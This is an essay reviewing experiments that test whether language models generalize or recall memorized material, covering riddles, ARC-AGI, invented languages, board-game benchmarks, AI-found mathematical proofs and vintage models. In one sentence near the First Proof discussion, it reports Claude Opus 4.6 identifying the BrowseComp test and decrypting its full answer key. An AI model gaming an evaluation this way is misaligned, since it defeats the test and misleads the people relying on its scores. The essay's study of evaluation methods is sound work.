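In earlier work by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5% on the two-place problems, and four of the five models now beat that score. GPT-5.4 at its lowest effort still solved 89% of the one-place problems. Whatever explains GPT-3's results in 2022, the best language models can now solve problems that use a scrambled alphabet.

The result is weaker evidence for a general method than it looks. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet, and the problems have been online for more than two years, so current models may have trained on them. This can happen to any counterfactual variant once it is published. Drawing a new random alphabet for every problem would fix this with little extra work. Long and colleagues also don't report whether the models could run code, which was the main issue in the previous round.

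Some of the low scores may also be misleading. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on the two-place problems that involve repairing a faulty sequence. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its problems of that type, but Webb and colleagues found that all ten answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched the key exactly, so they would have marked answers like these wrong.

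### Riddles with the trick removed

Scrambling the alphabet makes a problem harder, at least for some people, but Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found a change that makes problems easier. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so there is no trick to work out.

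Researchers gave 30 pairs of riddles, each a real riddle and an altered version, to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick that wasn't there.

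People mostly weren't fooled by the altered riddles, even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which could hint at a trick. So the models' errors don't seem to be just a sensible response to that hint. Difficulty can't explain the drop either, because the altered riddles were easier for people.

Fascendini and colleagues then measured memory directly by showing each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue. When a model had memorized a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. The recall view predicts this pattern, but a difference in difficulty between the versions wouldn't explain why memorization helped with one and hurt with the other.

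Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal answer, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. All nine models ran without extended reasoning and had to give a one-sentence explanation, so the finding is about their quick answers. Someone who thinks the models have a general method should predict that the gap will mostly close when they have time to reason. Testing this would be cheap, and the two camps ought to disagree about the result.

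### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple paper whose force Gary Marcus called undeniable, changed the size of a problem instead of its rules. It used four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A short rule generates every move, so a solver that knows the rule should be able to handle any size, apart from slips.

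The team compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on all four puzzles their accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. They suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

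Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attacked the test on three grounds:

- **Output limits.** A model needs about ten tokens (word fragments) to write down one move. Thirteen disks would therefore take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. In one replication a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
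- **Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the original study marked models wrong for failing to find one.
- **The form of the answer.** Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

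The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that a boat for four or more can always get everyone across, but a smaller boat for k people can manage at most 2k − 1 pairs. The original scores for six or more pairs are therefore worthless as evidence about reasoning, and the paper repeated the River Crossing experiment using only solvable cases. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable in 11 moves. Either of two proposed explanations would account for that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, while Lawsen argues that some puzzles require a search among many possible moves and the Tower of Hanoi requires almost none.

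Output limits explain much less. The full solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. A better defence is that small errors add up. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will write 2,550 in a row without an error only about 8% of the time. That could also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't prevent errors in using it. But a steady error rate should put the first error at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

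Success on Lawsen's program test barely favours either view, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. A model that had memorized the program would do as well as one that had worked it out. A more informative test would change a rule so that the textbook program makes an illegal move, and then ask for a program that works.

The experiment still shows only that reasoning models in early 2025 could not reliably write out several hundred exact moves, even when told how. It did not show that they lacked a general method, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 make a fundamental barrier look unlikely.

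### Words that nobody has used before

Another way to keep models from relying on memory is to use made-up words. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether models extend the patterns of English to such words as people do. In one experiment, four sentences establish that a "glempkit" is a container, in which Jim rinses it, corks it and lifts it by the rim. He then sips it. English speakers readily take a container to mean its contents, as in "I drank the bottle", but seldom take a substance to mean its container. So "he sipped the glempkit" should sound more natural than a sentence in which he chips a "tropmir", which earlier sentences described as a substance.

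Two human judges preferred the container version in 94% of 60 pairs. GPT-5.4 chose it in 75%, down from 90% with real words. GPT-4o-mini fell from 99% to 60%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 60 pairs. A test using only real words would have made GPT-4o-mini look better than GPT-5.4. Qwen3-32B hardly changed, going from 87% to 85%, but its figures aren't closely comparable with the others because the researchers scored it by the probability it assigned to each sentence, while the GPT models had to pick one.

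The models did worse at learning what people avoid saying. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and in an earlier study they also avoided putting invented adjectives that begin with "a-" before a noun. Even the largest models did not avoid this with invented words such as "asneld". Bonial and colleagues suggest that an odd combination gives a model something to interpret, whereas a combination that people avoid is absent from the text. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison with people is loose, because they produced their own sentences while the models chose between two. This class of adjectives also depends partly on sound, which a text-only model has to infer from spelling.

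The study is useful because it separates extending a pattern to new words from learning where the pattern stops applying, and a model can do the first without the second.

### Making the comparison fair

In most of these disputes, one side could blame the altered task after seeing the result. Three precautions would have prevented most of these excuses.

**The altered problem should be no harder than the original.** If it is harder, both views predict a drop in performance. Removing the trick from a riddle works well because the recall view predicts a drop, while an ordinary account of difficulty predicts a rise. Where no easier variant exists, the designer should at least keep the length, number of steps and answer format the same, and confirm that every problem has a solution.

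Experimenters should test people on the same items as the model, because the useful measure is how much more the model's score drops than theirs. When the blank in the digit matrix was moved, GPT-4 lost 33 points while people gained about 6. The people should see the same instructions as the model, and there should be enough of them to show whether the result depends on who took part. A human control shows only that the variant is fair to humans, and the variant may still require a separate skill that the model lacks. For example, people can count the steps between two letters in a scrambled list, but GPT-4 usually got that wrong.

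**Measuring the auxiliary skill separately lets experimenters account for it in their predictions.** Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary letter problems, and each scrambled problem also requires it to look up four letters. A separate test shows that it gets 90% of such look-ups right. If its errors are independent, a model with a perfectly general method should solve 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 59%, of the scrambled problems. That drop would match the general-method view's prediction, even though it looks like a serious failure. If the recall view predicts 20%, a few dozen problems will distinguish the two views.

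Testing separately whether a model can find letters' positions in the reordered alphabet is safer than letting it find them with code. When GPT-4 used code for this, it also turned the puzzle into arithmetic on ordinary numbers, which gave the critics a new objection. A separate look-up test leaves the puzzle unchanged. With such a test, both sides would also have had to say, before anyone saw a score, whether noticing that n follows t was part of the analogy.

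## Unfamiliar domains and unsolved problems

A counterfactual variant changes one rule of a familiar problem. Testers can go further and use an entirely unfamiliar problem from a held-out domain, which is a subject or kind of task that developers kept out of training or that testers believe is absent from it. If a model learns such a domain from a rulebook or a handful of examples, it probably isn't just blending similar cases, because its training should contain few of them.

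It is hard to know whether a domain is really absent from a model's training data, since outsiders rarely see that data. The research group Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of data have made the boundaries of training harder to understand. Even a complete list of the training documents wouldn't show how far a task is from them, since there is no agreed way to measure that distance. For example, an obscure board game has cards that the model has never seen, but it also has turns, hands and points, like thousands of other games.

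To judge whether a task is unfamiliar to a model, testers rely on indirect signs, such as whether it involves a language with few speakers or a puzzle that nobody has published. Experimenters who control all the training data don't need these signs, but they can usually have that control only with much smaller models.

### ARC-AGI

The best-known test of this kind grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A high score shows skill at a task, but developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building in knowledge of the task. A chess program may beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

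learning efficiency = difficulty of the generalization ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Under Chollet's measure, a system that masters a task after three examples rates higher than one that needs three million. Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to the developers, because a developer who knows the tasks in advance can prepare the system for them.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to another grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and a grasp of objects and simple shapes. He kept some of the puzzles secret. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test.

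That held up for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but the test used other puzzles that were not public.

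ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with more complex puzzles. OpenAI's public release of o3 scored about 3%, while people averaged 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. It describes the year's theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle using feedback. By the time the third version appeared in March 2026, The Decoder considered the first two effectively saturated, largely because of software developers had built around the models. Competition entries took longer to reach high scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the results announced on December 4, 2026, and that a system by Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

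ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score falls steeply as the player uses more actions. At launch, a model that took 100 actions where the reference person took 10 got 1% for that level. A model can therefore complete some levels and still score near zero. All the leading models scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

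Part of the trouble was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, a step called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later compared a similar pair of harnesses:

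| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found the same effect. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best score in the first. A tester who used only the standard harness would have blamed the model for some failures caused by the set-up. Many news reports instead credited the model with gains that came from the harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

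Adjusting a harness to suit some games doesn't necessarily help with others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* describes a study in which language models improved agent harnesses using one set of ARC-AGI-3 games. On held-out games, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4. The improvement may therefore have been specific to the practice games. The models' own abilities may also be specific to familiar games, because 25 of the games are public and companies may have trained on similar ones.

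### Did the threshold move?

Each time models passed one version of ARC-AGI, a harder one was available or in development. The designers may have been refining their claim about what AI lacks, or changing the threshold to keep that claim from being refuted.

Chollet answers that the first version of ARC-AGI tested only for a minimum. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), he called it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. In his view, a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt, and one that passed had some fluid intelligence, though the test couldn't show how much. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that could acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. On this account, each new version would measure what remains of the gap.

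This answer works well for the third version. ARC Prize warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. It also hypothesized that AI would keep needing more actions than people, even on games it solved. Astra then used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who had completed the level. ARC Prize published the failed hypothesis along with the result. That is a refinement, because ARC Prize made a definite claim about AI and dropped it when it turned out to be false.

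The answer works less well for the first version. In a June 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% would be AGI. Chollet said quite possibly, but added that he would want the model not to have been trained in anticipation of the test. Six months later o3 reached that range after training on the public puzzles, and Chollet now took a pass to mean only that a system had more than zero fluid intelligence. He had some grounds for discounting the result, since he had stated the condition about training beforehand, but he had still lowered his estimate of what a pass would show.

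First scores are also subject to a selection effect. The designers look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, so a new version will start with low scores whether the gap between people and models is wide or nearly closed. Those scores shouldn't change anyone's view of the gap. The time models take to catch up is better evidence. They took about five years on the first version, about one on the second and less than nine months on the third. Someone who expects a lasting gap could predict the minimum time models will need to catch up on the fourth version before anyone builds it.

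ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. Skill at working out the rules of a small game may not carry over to working out what a client wants.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. One of the researchers learned the language from the same materials and took the same test. The scores measure how closely the letters of a translation match those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

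| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The model trailed the person by more when translating into Kalamang than into English. That makes sense, because a model translating into English can fill gaps with plausible English, whereas nothing in its training helps it guess a Kalamang word ending. Google reported the next year that Gemini 1.5, with the grammar in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

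*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models had learned to translate by applying a grammar's rules, as they appeared to have done. The study separated the grammar's explanations from its many translated example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A small, conventional translation model trained on the example sentences did about as well as a large language model with the book.

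The follow-up is a good model for resolving this kind of dispute. Both camps could explain the original scores but disagreed about which part of the book was responsible, so removing one part at a time distinguishes between their explanations. The result favours the view that those models learned by comparing cases rather than by following stated rules. They still learned something about a new language without retraining, which they couldn't have done just by looking up stored answers.

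Cotra had found this kind of experiment unsatisfying because the models didn't have to become fluent. A stricter version would now need a language other than Kalamang, because the Kalamang grammar is freely available online and a current model may have trained on it.

### Programming in languages that few people use

Someone who understands programming should be able to pick up a new programming language from its manual. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested this with five esoteric languages, invented mostly as jokes or intellectual exercises. Public code in these languages is 1,000 to 100,000 times rarer than Python code. Models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming tests scored 0% to 11% on comparable problems in the esoteric languages.

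This design has an advantage over most others because the rarity of the languages is easy to measure. But some of these languages are also extremely awkward to use. Brainfuck has just eight commands. Four of them move along a row of numbers or change one of the numbers by 1, and the rest handle input, output and loops, so even multiplying two numbers takes nested loops. A good Python programmer with the manual would probably struggle too.

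People who think models have a general method should therefore also expect low scores. Suppose they give a 70% chance of a score below 20%, and sceptics give 95%. The low score then favours the sceptics' view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do much better.

Two changes would make the test more informative. The first is to invent a language that is about as convenient as Python but has different keywords and a few different rules, which would increase the distance from familiar languages without adding much difficulty. The second is to let models write and run code, since a competent programmer facing Brainfuck might write the solution in Python and then build a translator. As with the scrambled alphabet, the two camps would first have to agree whether using a translator counts as solving the problem.

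### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI's EBR-bench addresses the distance problem differently, by measuring how much a model improves during the test. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. A model plays the same opening segment ten times, taking notes during and between games, and can complete up to 21 objectives in each game. Only the last two games count, so the model is free to experiment in the first eight.

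In the version that Epoch AI published in July 2026, the models showed almost no learning. Their scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 games, while an experienced human had completed 20 objectives. The models also rarely tried new strategies. A player's deck of cards represents both health and remaining time, and careless play uses it up. An expert gets about 15 rounds out of a deck, compared with 7.7 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for random play. With a strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI interpreted this as evidence that AI systems remain fairly limited by what they trained on, but warned that better settings might improve their play.

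GPT-6 Astra soon got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI then banned the card because it bypassed most of the skills the game was supposed to test. The ban looks a little like moving the threshold, since the best human player had used the same card. But Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that removing the card made no significant difference to several other models, and that Astra's published score comes from a run without it. Leading models now average above the median human score.

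A high score alone doesn't show that a model learned from playing. Epoch AI therefore added a comparison with a second run in which the model gets only two games and must do its best immediately:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

This controls for knowledge of the game from training, which would raise both numbers and leave the difference about the same unless the model was near the maximum. In the summer, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

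The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its researchers' contacts, and two dropped out. It measured learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. The players knew the first games wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. An outside audit concluded that the benchmark probably understates what models can learn, partly because of how it handles their notes and memory. Epoch AI accepted some of this criticism but wanted to test models as people would normally use them. Memory settings had mattered for ARC-AGI-3 too, and on EBR-bench they changed one model's score by 13 percentage points.

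Popular games make weaker tests of generalization. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that within months leading models went from barely winning the game to winning over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But players have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so the improvement could reflect better strategy, better recall of other people's strategy, or both.

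### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data because nobody has written it. Mathematics is especially suitable for such tests because experts or a computer can check a new answer. Four results from 2026 show what AI can do on unsolved mathematical problems.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows barely faster than n itself. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this and that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Some arrangements therefore have at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large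 n.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point in space to another point using sums of terms such as 3x²y. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, people working with the model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

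On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

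In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was probably the most famous problem in mathematics. It states that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

### What the proofs refute

These results refute the claim that a language model can only reproduce or paraphrase answers people have already written, since one genuine counterexample is enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results available by July an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research. These results also refute the stronger claim that models break down whenever a problem requires a long argument nobody has made before.

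An AI could have memorized the answer to an unsolved problem only if somebody had solved it in a paper that everyone forgot. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* mentions a proof from the company Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. This explanation is very hard to believe for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had followed every serious attempt for more than a century. It is more plausible for some of the lesser-known problems among OpenAI's 372.

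The claim that models only recombine known ideas can still be defended, at least in a weaker form. A proof checker can confirm every step without showing where the ideas came from, and almost all human proofs also build on earlier ones. The distance problem also applies here. Mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems decades ago, so a sceptic can always point to a similar problem that has already been solved. But a sceptic who used to say that these problems needed a fundamentally new idea now has to accept either that AI had one or that recombination was enough. Mathematicians could make future cases more informative by recording which open problems they think need a new concept before any model attempts them, then examining the successful proofs.

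The kind of problem also matters. Disproving the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures required finding an object with certain properties. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a mathematician points out that finding such constructions is important but only part of research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required more than a construction because it had to cover infinitely many cases. None of the four results required the AI to choose a worthwhile question, which Ord considers a separate ability.

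Rapid AI progress in mathematics is weak evidence about work without checkable answers, because people who think that skill stays within checkable subjects expected it, and so did people who think that skill spreads. To distinguish these views, an experiment would have to take a task that intensive mathematical training doesn't cover, such as planning a project, and compare how well models do it before and after that training.

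### Why the number of attempts matters

An announced proof shows that a model can succeed, but not how often it does. Suppose a weak model has a 0.1% chance of solving any given open problem and a strong model has a 10% chance. If a company tries 4,000 problems, even the weak model has a 98% chance of solving at least one. A report of at least one success would favour the strong model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. If someone had named a single problem in advance and the model had solved it, the ratio would be 100.

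For this reason, Epoch AI wants results in mathematics to be reported with the number of problems the model attempted. OpenAI's October release included this number. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is far too high for a model that succeeds only by rare luck, though "progress" includes partial results, and one prompt may start a long process in which a model tries many approaches.

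The success rate also depends on which problems are counted. Specialists have failed to solve some open problems for generations, while others have received little attention. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raised the question of how hard humans had tried to solve the Erdős problems for which there were early AI solutions. A useful record would include failures, group the problems by past human effort, and report a success rate for each group.

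### The Fields medallists' letter

In September 2026, Tao posted a letter in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of open problems as benchmarks. The signatories included Peter Scholze and June Huh. According to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), they accepted that AI had solved important problems in several fields, but objected to companies measuring their models by the number of problems solved and announcing results on a product-launch schedule.

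When companies use AI to solve open problems, mathematicians are left to check and explain the results. Hurried publication also leaves little time to trace where an idea came from, which creates a serious risk of plagiarism. Tao has described good problems as a non-renewable resource. A good problem is hard but approachable, and people working on it develop concepts that eventually reach textbooks. If a company solves the problem for a score, some of that work may never happen. In remarks quoted by Willison, Tao worried that mathematicians now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions.

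Ordinary test questions are expensive to write, but they can be replaced. Huxiu cites an estimate by Nick Heiner, an engineer at Surge AI, that 1,000 good tasks for coding agents cost nearly $15 million to write and that about a third need replacing each year. Nobody can commission a replacement for a problem that a field took decades to recognize as important. An experiment that needs hundreds of such problems would be hard to justify if a design that used fewer could answer the same question.

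In First Proof, an earlier project, eleven mathematicians contributed unpublished problems from their own research and posted the answers in encrypted form. This design provides research-quality problems without using up any open ones, and the number of problems is public. However, the answers stay secret only as long as the key does. During BrowseComp, a web-search test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test, found the encryption method in its public code, and wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers.

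## Models trained on restricted or invented data

In all the tests described so far, a sceptic can object that the model may have seen something similar in training. Researchers can answer this objection by training a model from scratch on data they choose. They might leave out everything written after a certain date, delete one kind of sentence, or make up a language. They then know much more about what the model hasn't seen than anyone who tests a commercial chatbot.

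The main drawback is cost, which limits almost all of these experiments to small models. Applying the results to large models requires a further argument.

### The Einstein test

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an "Einstein Test" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis presented success on this test as a sign of true AGI.

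The test has an advantage over unsolved problems because we know that somebody found the answer a few years after the cutoff. When a model fails on an unsolved problem, the reason may be that nobody could solve it.

Whether this test can distinguish the two views depends on the cutoff date. Einstein had his idea about the falling man in 1907 and published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration that year. In 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A complete library from 1911 would contain both papers. Zahavy doubts only that a model could make Einstein's jump, not that it could work out the consequences, so a pass with a 1911 cutoff would be compatible with that view. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, the training data would include special relativity but not the jump, and the two sides would predict different results.

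The wording of the question matters too, because the testers know which facts turned out to be important and could hint at them. Asking what a person in free fall would feel, for example, gives away much of the answer. One fair method would be to build the prompt only from puzzles that physicists had raised in print before the cutoff. The testers should also fix the number of attempts in advance.

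### A model from 1930

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest one they knew of in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Training it took about a fifteenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

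The team also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computing but trained on web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

One experiment tested whether vintage models could learn Python, a programming language from 1991. Researchers put a few example functions in the prompt and asked for a new one. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts worked. Vintage models did far worse than modern ones, which had seen code on the web, but larger vintage models did slowly and steadily better.

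The models' correct programs were all simple one-liners or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places. Talkie wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

Success within 100 attempts might show generalization, but a model that swapped the sign in only one attempt in 50 would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A good control would be to count how often the model swaps the sign when doing so is wrong. The trend with model size could be more informative than any single program. A sceptic should expect improvement to stall at programs that require more than editing an example, while someone who thinks larger models learn more general methods should expect them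 to write longer and more original programs.

In April the team was training a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. It estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Scanning errors are a serious obstacle, because every page from before 1931 began on paper and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanning is more accurate, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on old text. Talkie's weaknesses may therefore come partly from garbled text, which wasn't a problem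 in its web-trained twin's data.

### Leaks from the future

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but later text still got into the training data of their own model, talkie. Libraries misdate documents, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. The team trained a filter to catch such material, but talkie's answers still identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. Its answers also included some accurate details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

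A conversation may not reveal these leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes talkie's answer that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter worked. Even a tiny percentage of leaked text can also be a large amount. If 0.01% of talkie's training data were modern, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books.

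Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to exclude later information from the training data. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. To measure how much later information remained, they asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events from before and after the models' cutoffs. The table uses their more lenient marking, which requires correct information about the event but not its year. The last column gives scores on easy multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would get about 25%.

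| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events explained correctly | Later events explained correctly | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

The low leakage figures may understate how much leaked, because these models retain little of their training data. TypewriterLM could explain only a fifth of the events that its training data should cover. If it can explain the same share of leaked events, about 3% of later events leaked. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents, or lower, since a model can sometimes guess what happened from the wording of the question.

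Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue had listed under the year they began. Decades of later issues therefore passed the date filter. A leak like this would be particularly damaging for an Einstein test because physicists discussed relativity in long-running journals.

Another statistical check measures how poorly a model predicts a text, by adding up −log₂ of the probability the model gave each token and dividing by the text's length in bytes. Vintage models do worse on descriptions of events after their cutoffs. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, shows no such decline, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict. But the check averages over many events, so it can't rule out a few leaks.

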